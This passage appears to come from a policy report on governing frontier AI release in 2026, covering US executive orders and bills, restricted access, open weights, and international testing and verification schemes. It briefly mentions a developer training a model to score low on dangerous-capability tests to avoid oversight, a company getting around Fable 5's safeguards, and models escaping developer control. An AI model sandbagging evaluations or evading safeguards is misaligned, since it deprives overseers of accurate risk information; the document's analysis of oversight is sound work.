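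Since tests are better at proving danger than safety, a regulator could start by blocking the release of only those models that show a specific dangerous ability and have inadequate safeguards. It would allow the release of other models without certifying that they are safe, and would miss some dangers.

### The American framework of 2026

On paper, the US government has only the weakest of the four powers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that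 its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

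In practice the government has gone much further. In June, it forced Anthropic to take two models offline and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. By July, officials were deciding which companies could use new frontier models, two people told CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) had predicted that taking part in the framework might be nearly compulsory, because a company that declined could attract national security scrutiny.

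The secrecy has drawn criticism from people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not know which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use or who the trusted partners are. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), he accepts that the government must hide details that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. When a model passes or fails, the public can't tell whether the result reflects the model's safety or its developer's relationship with the government.

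This is a strong objection to secret criteria, though some criteria are hard to publish safely. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, or to score low on a test where a high score would bring it under the framework. The government could still publish the kinds of ability it tests for, roughly what level counts as dangerous, and who makes the decision.

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants mandatory vetting instead. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that the government already has a veto in practice and uses it unpredictably, so a law would restrain officials as well as companies. A developer can also leave a voluntary system at any time. Sexton would make decisions temporary and reversible where possible, give defenders of critical infrastructure access first, and raise the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation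 from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

Sexton acknowledges the drawbacks. Agencies can take years, and the FDA approved one sunscreen ingredient only in June 2026, long after people in Europe and Asia had begun using it. A president could also abuse a legal power over releases. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would make abuse harder, but a hostile administration's orders under it would be easier to defend in court than the improvised orders of June.

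### Google's proposal and the bills in Congress

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI similar to FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds to police itself under government supervision. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

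Requiring companies to have their models tested does not require the models to pass, so such a body would also need clear powers over models that fail. Nguyen and colleagues worry more about its independence. They compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. They would not let industry money fund the writing of standards, and would tie companies' funding to guaranteed access so that neither could be quietly withdrawn. They would also reserve seats for allied governments, which are unlikely to trust a purely American industry body.

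By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in when the government has to act.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three bills to drug approval. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July relied on private auditors, who would report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model, even during development. Sexton complained that this version never required anyone to consider,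 before release, whether to block a model.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and by then developers will probably have released several more generations of models.

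Other proposals fall between requiring developers to share information and letting the government refuse a release. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November, would give the NSA 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Like the drug law of 1938, this would put pressure on officials to finish in time.

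Under a bill Anthropic has drafted itself, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model could foreseeably cause a catastrophe in the near future. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or badly injured, or over $1 billion in damage, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). A judge would be a useful check on the kind of order Anthropic received in June. But the government would have to prove its case quickly, with evidence largely from the developer, and Anthropic has an interest in making its own products hard to block.

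| Design | Strongest power after testing | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2026, on paper | To see the model early and help choose its first users | NSA and other agencies |
| Google's proposal | To review a model for up to 30 days, at first by consent | A new American standards body |
| American AI Security Act | To delay release by 30 to 60 days and set conditions | NSA |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | To suspend a model in an emergency | Secretary of Commerce |
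| Anthropic's draft bill | To stop a model by court order | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| SAFE AI Act | To block a model, and to limit the growth of capabilities | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | To withhold the approval that every covered release needs | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |

Most of these designs focus on release. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in an outline for legislation that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That would cover internal use, which a rule about release would miss.

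### Ways to limit access

Controlled access gives a regulator an option between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it to nobody. Only approved users get the model, or some of its abilities. The methods below all depend on the model staying on servers that the developer or a trusted partner controls.

The developer can ask customers to prove who they are. This deters casual misuse and gives investigators a name, though criminals can buy or steal someone else's account. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer can also ask customers how they plan to use them. Most customers have no good reason to want a model that writes cyberattacks, but a firm that tests its clients' defences does.

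Access controls can also differ by function. Everyone might get help finding flaws in their own code, while only approved users could ask the model to turn a flaw into a working attack. The two functions are difficult to keep apart, because a defender may need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious.

Software can monitor use of the model for suspicious activity, such as a hospital's account scanning a stranger's network. The developer then has to protect the monitoring records from theft, because logs of a security team's work may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

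In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This resembles a phased drug trial but provides weaker evidence of safety. Patients in a late-stage trial are similar to the people who will later take the drug, whereas a developer picks its first users because it trusts them, so their good behaviour is poor evidence of what criminals would do. A staged release can still reveal accidents and bugs, and it gives defenders time to prepare before more people get access.

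If something goes wrong, the developer can close an account, switch off a function or withdraw the whole model, but it can't take back what users have already learned from the model. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted much of the concern, involved an unreleased model in a test, so the bill apparently wouldn't cover it.

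### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best-known attempt at controlled access. The model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, and anyone with access to it could have found and exploited many of the same flaws. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology became more widely available. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model.

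At first the companies chose who got access, and they often included large business customers. This made some sense, because the maker of a popular browser can fix a flaw for hundreds of millions of people. It did less for a small hospital or water company with old software and no security team. The executive order of 2 June directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to check reported flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July.

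Hatheway acknowledged that many people saw Anthropic's decision as responsible, but pointed out that the public was relying on a few executives' discretion. Another company might have released the same model to everyone. The controls were also not perfect. A few contractors accessed Mythos Preview without its biological filters that month.

Nobody has published how many of the flaws had fixes by the time other models caught up, so it is hard to say how much the head start improved safety. Finding flaws had clearly become faster than fixing them, since software makers still had to confirm each one, write a repair and persuade customers to install it. A restricted release is useful only while that work stays ahead of the attackers.

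Mythos also changed who made release decisions. Officials grew more worried about such models after Anthropic described what the model could do, and the June order followed. Within two weeks, the government had intervened directly in the release of the next version.

### Limits by nationality

On 12 June, days after Anthropic introduced two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both offline for everyone. It presumably had no quick way to check every user's citizenship, and a ban based on nationality also covers foreigners who live and work in the United States.

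According to Sexton, the order came after another company found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. Sexton doubts that the government treated developers equally, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order. Sexton cites a comparison of the two models' coding, which is weak evidence that they were equally dangerous. But the suspicion is understandable, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year and the company was suing to overturn the label.

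On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again, to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". A few hours earlier, OpenAI had announced a restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI complied with the government's request but said it did not want this process to become the long-term default. The government later also lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, without explaining why.

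Nationality is a crude measure of risk. A ban on foreign users would exclude a Finnish hospital's security team but not an American criminal. Such a ban is easier to defend as a way to give one country a head start on securing its systems. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic then offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations.

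Other countries still get some protection from such a release. When an American company repairs its operating system, customers in Nairobi and Oslo can install the same update. But attackers can learn from the published repair where the flaw was, which endangers anyone slow to install it. American partners also have little reason to examine a foreign tax authority's own software or the settings on a foreign power company's network. Those organizations need to use the model themselves or have someone they trust do it. In two British pilots, government teams used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, which gives some idea of what a government without access would miss.

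The administration reversed its policy towards Britain in October after lobbying by British ministers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he also said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. Britain has the best-funded institute of its kind and a close alliance with Washington. Most countries have neither, so they would need an agreed right of access, or at least a promise of early warnings and repairs, before they could depend on another country's release decisions.

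### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls works once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer has no more control over downloaded copies than over stolen ones. A licence may forbid misuse, but the people most likely to cause harm are the least likely to obey it.

Giving the weights only to approved users is not much safer. Suppose 1,000 approved people each have a one in 1,000 chance of leaking their copy, independently of one another. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that at least one of them does so is

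1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%

and one leak is enough for everyone to have the model permanently. Meta's LLaMA leaked in much this way in 2023. If the same 1,000 people use the model through the developer's servers, a dishonest user can do harm only until the developer notices and closes the account.

A developer can move from restricted to open release at any time but can never move back. This is a good reason to delay open release when a model has new and dangerous abilities, even if the danger later turns out to be small.

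There are also good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can study the model's internals without asking the developer's permission, which outside evaluators of closed models have struggled to get. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there. Small companies can build on it without depending on a rival's prices. Open models limit the power that a few developers, and the governments that control them, have over everyone else.

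The events of June made that last argument much stronger. Customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington that they could not appeal. No government could have switched off a model that customers had already downloaded. For a country outside the United States and China, a somewhat less capable open model may be safer to build on than a better one that could suddenly become unavailable.

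The case for open release depends on what the model adds to those already available. If people can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little danger and brings most of the benefits. If the model can find thousands of unknown software flaws that nobody has repaired yet, open release lets attackers and defenders find them at the same time, and attackers can exploit them before customers install updates. A regulator could ask the developer to withhold the weights until the repairs are in place, and then reconsider. This would work less well for biological abilities, because a software update cannot protect people from biological threats.

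Restrictions may also only delay wider access, because other developers keep improving their own models and some of them will be in countries that allow or encourage open release. If one of them publishes the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, anyone who fails another government's vetting for a similar model can download the published one instead.

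## How countries could rely on one assessment

Few governments can test a frontier model before its release, and those with the ability have little reason to repeat an ally's recent tests. Developers don't want thirty institutes examining the same model one after another. Relying on one assessment would help governments that can't run their own tests and reduce repeated testing, but countries would first have to agree on what they were accepting.

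An assessment contains findings and a judgement. A finding might be that a model took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The judgement might be that the developer can release the model anyway, because its safeguards are strong enough. Another country could accept the finding but reject the judgement, perhaps because its hospitals run old software that nobody maintains. Countries mainly need good methods and some trust to share findings, but a country that adopts another's judgement lets foreigners decide how much risk its people will bear.

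### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's assessment as its own. Suppose a developer finishes a model and the institute in its home country tests it, using methods that a partner country has approved. The home institute sends the partner a confidential report. The partner's regulator checks that the tests cover what its own law requires and accepts them instead of repeating them, though it may ask for an extra test, such as one of the safeguards in the partner country's language. Each government then decides about release in its own market.

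If the developer lied to the testers, the home country's authorities have to punish it. If the home institute did careless work, the partner's main remedy is to stop accepting its reports.

Countries may have to rely on one assessment for the most sensitive tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties and concludes that institutes would probably need to recognise each other's results. An institute may get the necessary access and security clearances only for models built in its own country, so other countries would have to use its findings.

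Countries already rely on one assessment in some other industries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of China, which accepts a foreign flight crew licence if the country that issued it applies at least the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. For electrical goods, the International Electrotechnical Commission has its testing bodies review one another and does not let countries repeat the tests. Both systems depend on detailed common standards. For AI models, governments have so far agreed on little more than how to run automated tests.

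Relying on one assessment also means everyone shares its mistakes. Suppose an evaluation misses a dangerous ability one time in five. Two independent evaluations would both miss it only one time in 25, so countries that drop the second test give up a lot of protection. The real loss is probably smaller, because two institutes with the same methods tend to overlook the same things. Partners could keep some of the protection by repeating a random sample of each other's tests, as the engineers did with the pollution readings in Gujarat. These repeat tests would also discourage an institute from being lenient with its own country's companies.

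### What the Network can do

The Network of national AI institutes is the natural place to organise mutual recognition. The EU and nine countries, including the United States and Britain, founded it in 2024. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they met in San Diego in December 2025 and removed "safety" from its name, made the science of measurement their focus and made Britain the coordinator.

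The Network publishes guidance and gives institutes a place to compare methods. It cannot make a developer hand over a model, or make a member share a result or accept someone else's. Its members plan to work next on tests of AI agents. Some also cooperate in pairs. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to work together on good practice and share research findings, as AISI announced. Such cooperation helps prepare for mutual recognition, but sharing research is a much smaller commitment than accepting a partner's assessment of a particular model.

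Members also have different reasons for taking part. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the United States wants practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other members may reasonably question whether an institute with that aim would assess an American company's model impartially.

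Partners can rely only on findings they are allowed to see. In June 2026, Gizmodo cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had directed the American institute, CAISI, to stop publishing its reports. CAISI was expected to keep testing models inside the government. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The institute could still share its findings with allies in confidence, but the Network's rules would not require it to.

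### Britain's access to American models

Membership did not guarantee that Britain could test a new model before its release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to the model, and that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

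Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American authorities test new models first. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It is still unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request.

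The administration reversed the policy in October. On the 12th, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked, NDTV Profit reported.

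The American demand to test first was in itself compatible with mutual recognition, since a developer's home institute would normally test first anyway. But a recognition agreement would also have given Britain the American findings, and perhaps a date by which it could run its own tests. Britain instead had voluntary agreements with the companies, and a request from the White House was apparently enough to interrupt them.

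American policy had already changed abruptly that summer. After the government lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the US approach volatile and warned that it undercut global safety and governance.

### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would put more pressure on governments by certifying countries instead of companies or models.

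A group of willing countries would first create the IAIO and agree on minimum standards. Each country would write the standards into its own law and have a regulator enforce them. That regulator, or an evaluator it accepts, would test the models built in the country and decide whether the developer could release them. The IAIO would then check whether each country had passed the right laws and could reliably enforce them, and certify those that met both conditions.

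The certificate matters because members would ban imports of products that contain AI from countries without one, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A developer that broke the rules would answer to its own country's regulator. If a government tolerated violations, its country would lose the certificate, and all the country's AI companies would lose access to members' markets.

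Aviation works much like this. ICAO audits how well each country supervises its airlines but cannot ground a plane. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. The threat works because airlines want to fly there. In shipping, ports can similarly detain or turn away ships from countries that do not meet international standards.

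This design would expose few secrets to foreigners, because American officials would examine American developers and Chinese officials Chinese ones, while the IAIO would look mainly at laws and regulators. Small countries that cannot afford a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies for them. But setting the standards may itself require secret knowledge. For example, a new algorithm might let developers reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing. The compute threshold should then fall, but the country that knows about the algorithm may not want to explain why. Trager and colleagues suggest that the country could recommend a lower threshold without giving the technical reason, though they admit this would persuade fewer people.

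Enforcement is another problem for international agreements, because each member would rather leave it to the others to punish a violator. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from uncertified states would risk its own certificate, so members would punish violators by default. The same rule could make the system fragile, because if one very large market left, the remaining members would have to cut off trade with it or abandon the rule.

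Planes and ships are also much easier to stop than software. Customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified chatbot to design a car. Members could more realistically restrict the sale of models and of services built directly on them. Even then, few countries seem likely to ban all American AI because an international body had found fault with American regulation. Certification would probably work best on countries that need access to the members' markets more than the members need those countries' models.

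### When a developer would comply

Market access can also influence a developer directly, even if its own government does not care. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year from a model. (These numbers are invented.) Complying with the members' rules costs $0.1 billion in tests and paperwork, and delays the model's release worldwide by 30 days. The delay costs

20 × 30/365 ≈ $1.64 billion

in lost sales, so the total cost of complying is about $1.74 billion. If the company refuses, it loses its sales in member countries for a year. With s as the members' share of its revenue, it does better by complying if

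20 × s > 1.74

which means that s must be more than about 8.7%. The tests and paperwork account for only half a percentage point of this. The rest is due to the delay, so a regulator that wants cooperation should worry more about its speed than about the length of its forms.

The calculation assumes that the company is certain to pass the assessment, that members can block all its sales, that the model would otherwise sell steadily for a full year, and that customers lost during the delay come back. The required share changes a lot if these assumptions are wrong.

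| Change to the example | Share of revenue members need |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The delay applies only in member countries | 0.5% |
| Half the sales in member countries continue through resellers | 17% |
| The delay lasts 90 days | 25% |
| A new model replaces this one after four months | 26% |
| The company expects a one in five chance that it may not release the model anywhere | 27% |

If the delay applies only in member countries, companies lose little by complying, but those countries get little protection from a model that criminals can use elsewhere. The last row is more worrying because members would have the least influence over the developers they most need to check. A company that thinks its model is safe has little to lose from a test, while one that suspects its model is dangerous may prefer to give up a quarter of its market to avoid one.

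The calculation does not apply to developers with no sales to lose, which may include those that publish their weights, work for a state or use the model only internally. A government can also forbid its companies to give their models to foreign testers, even if the companies want to.

### An inspection agency

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The AI agency would likewise set standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. Unlike the IAIO, it would examine companies and data centres directly.

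The agency would grow out of existing institutions in five phases. National institutes would first test models, then share data and methods through the Network. Governments would agree on common safeguards at the AI summits they have held since 2023. The agency would then monitor compliance, at first only by checking whether companies had published what they promised. Inspections of data centres would come last. National regulators would still decide whether models could be released, and the agency would report whether companies and governments were following the standards.

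Belfield expects this to take years or even decades. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but governments didn't agree on its inspection model until the early 1970s. Companies may also resist. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. Belfield would limit AI inspections to the largest data centres, where inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips to confirm that nobody had tampered with their monitoring equipment.

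To punish violations, a second agreement would require members to stop selling large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency found in breach. The ban would hurt because a few allied countries control the supply chain, and chips go out of date too quickly for anyone to stockpile enough. A country could buy them again once it returned to compliance. Belfield acknowledges that the ban would encourage smuggling and anger countries that want to buy chips, and that the proposal depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing. If companies learn to train them with less, or to spread the training over many small sites, withholding chips will be much less effective.

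The nuclear comparison also fails because an AI agency would need to inspect different countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Trager and colleagues note, inspectors verify only what countries without nuclear weapons declare. An AI agency would be most useful in the countries that lead the field, above all the United States. These countries have the most secrets to protect, and a chip ban would hardly deter the United States, which designs the best chips. Nuclear violations go to the UN Security Council, whose process is slow and political, and AI developers may release several models before it reaches a decision.

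### A treaty with a conditional pause

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty requiring governments to stop a model's development only if national institutes found the risk unacceptable. Even before such a finding, any model above a compute threshold would need outside tests during development, and its developer would need audits of its security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

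Public institutes would run the most sensitive tests, with grey-box or white-box access, and decide when to run them. Accredited private firms could handle the audits. The institutes would also set the compute threshold and revise it as algorithms improve. The choice of threshold would be contentious, because earlier treaty proposals range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, all well below the threshold in American state laws.

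Making the pause conditional could attract governments that would never agree to stop AI development altogether. They would accept some oversight now and have to halt a project only if the evidence of danger became serious. But the treaty would need a clearer rule for models about which the evidence is uncertain. Scholefield and colleagues want institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet require a pause only when institutes determine that it does. Institutes will often be unable to establish either, since a test that finds no danger is weak evidence of safety. They might pause nearly everything if developers have to prove safety, but will let some dangerous models through if they have to prove danger themselves.

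Each government would be responsible for pausing its own developers. The recommendations set no penalty for a government that refuses, although Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. They think the treaty could be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

| Design | Who tests | Who decides | What countries share | What happens to a rule-breaker |
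|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | The developer's home institute | Each government, for its own market | Test reports and methods | Partners stop accepting a careless institute's reports |
| Certification of countries | National regulators, or the IAIO on request | National regulators on models, the IAIO on certificates | Standards and evidence of enforcement | An uncertified country loses trade in AI |
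| Inspection agency | National institutes, with agency inspectors checking compliance | National regulators on models, the agency on compliance | Monitoring data and inspection results | A country in breach loses access to advanced chips |
| Conditional treaty | Public institutes, with private firms for audits | The institutes on risk, governments on enforcement | Test results and computing records | A developer has to pause, but a government that refuses faces no set penalty |

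Countries could combine these designs. Mutual recognition is the easiest to start, because two institutes can try it without a new organisation. Its main weakness is that neither partner can do much if the other stops cooperating. Certification and chip controls would give members a way to respond, but only if they were willing to accept the drawbacks of using them.

### What countries would have to verify

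Any of these arrangements requires countries to trust what others tell them about models they cannot inspect. They would at least want to know that nobody was secretly training a large model, and that the version on sale was the one the evaluators tested.

Large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide completely. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs records and financial intelligence the most feasible verification methods, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, devices built into chips. Customs data can show who bought the chips. Satellites and infrared cameras can find the data centres, and power consumption gives a rough idea of how busy they are. Governments can do some of this without the other country's permission. The first nuclear arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on similar methods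 because the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory.

Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A government needs that information from the companies that run the computers. These companies could report large computing jobs and verify who their customers are, as banks do. If they reported to a common authority, it might also notice when a developer split one training run among several providers. A state that wanted to hide a project would presumably use its own data centre and report nothing.

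Chips could one day provide some of the evidence. An inspector could detect a smuggled chip by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. In another proposal, inspectors would send randomly chosen chips a calculation that leaves no capacity for other work, and a late answer would suggest that the chip was doing undeclared work. These methods need secure hardware that many existing chips lack, so countries would have to replace or modify them. The methods also do little about small models that gain their ability from distillation or long reasoning, because no suspiciously large training run takes place.

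An evaluator could check that a developer released the tested version by calculating a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. Anyone can download an open-weight model and compare the codes. For a closed model, an inspector would need access to the developer's servers and would also have to confirm that they used that file to answer customers' requests. Attestation by the chips could help with this, although current hardware has gaps.

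A matching hash shows only that the weights have not changed. The developer can still make the product more dangerous by changing the filters, the system prompt or the tools. A different hash shows that the weights have changed, but not whether the change is harmless or dangerous. A foreign regulator could buy ordinary customer accounts and repeat some of the original tests through them, which would make it hard for the developer to give the regulator special treatment. Very different answers would justify an investigation, but small differences would be hard to interpret because a model's answers vary even when nothing has been changed.

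Present methods could probably reveal a very large new data centre, but they cannot reliably show what a government or company is doing inside it. Countries that trust each other can learn much of the rest from documents and visits. Rivals would need either intrusive inspections or better hardware.

### Domestic law with effects abroad

A country can regulate foreign developers before there is a treaty. The EU already does this by setting conditions for access to its market. By the calculation above, one market with more than about 9% of a developer's revenue could be enough to make the developer comply. Companies sometimes follow a strict law everywhere because making separate versions of a product would cost more. Other governments may also copy the law, as many did with Europe's data protection rules.

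Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, considered how Britain could use this approach. They summarised a meeting of experts held while the government was preparing a law on frontier AI. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, so that it would not have to test every model itself. It would keep the power to act directly in an emergency. To limit that power, the law might cover foreign companies only if their systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country.

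An AI regulator could accept a foreign assessment of a model but suspend the model if new evidence suggested that the assessment was wrong, unless the weights were already public. Aviation offers a precedent. Britain normally relies on other countries to supervise their airports, but in 2015 it stopped all flights between Britain and Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after a Russian airliner that had taken off there crashed.

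The approach suits large markets best. If a small country sets its own conditions, developers may stay away, so it would do better to copy a larger neighbour's rules or accept that neighbour's assessments. If several large markets set different rules, developers would again face the duplicate tests that mutual recognition is meant to avoid.

A national law also serves the country that passes it, and its effects abroad may be unwelcome. The American order that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June 2026 had worldwide effect without any international agreement. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued it for fear that foreign intelligence services could get hold of the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

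## Whether the rules can be tried out first

Governments that rely on each other's tests need some evidence that those tests are good enough to rely on. They could gather it in a regulatory trial, a limited run of a rule or procedure meant to show whether it works before it binds everyone. Such a trial can test three separate things: whether people can carry out the procedure with the access, staff and time it assumes, whether different assessors reach the same conclusion about the same model, and whether the rule reduces harm.

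A good answer to one of these questions does not help answer the others. Ten institutes could finish a test on time and agree on the result even if the test failed to measure the ability that matters. Almost all the evidence so far concerns procedure and agreement.

### One model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B to prepare for the founding meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They wanted to learn about joint testing, so they used two public benchmarks even though the scores would reveal little about Llama. The best models already scored nearly full marks on both. GSM8K consists of maths problems for schoolchildren. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which the text doesn't answer some of the questions, so it also measures how often a model makes up an answer. *A Pilot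 Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes the exercise.

| Institute | GSM8K, accuracy | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams met weekly, exchanged code and logs, and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

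Singapore would probably have reported 89.9% in good faith if it had worked alone, which is a strong argument for a second test. But the later agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the teams had already seen each other's numbers. People look hard for a mistake in a result that differs from the others and tend to stop looking once it matches. If all three teams had shared the same faulty code, they would have agreed on a wrong result from the start.

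The gaps on SQuAD 2.0 came instead from how much help each team gave the model. The American team let it reason before answering and spent extra time improving its instructions. The other two teams gave basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning, though Singapore added four examples. None of the three scores is a mistake, since each measures what Llama can do with a certain amount of help. But if a law had set a threshold at 80, only the American test would have put the model above it. Countries therefore have to agree on how much help evaluators should give a model before they can accept each other's scores. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reported that the teams discussed registering their plans before testing, agreeing on how to report negative results, and publishing the range of scores that different prompts produce.

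The American institute also ran a third benchmark in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. That problem led to the next exercise.

### The exercises of 2025

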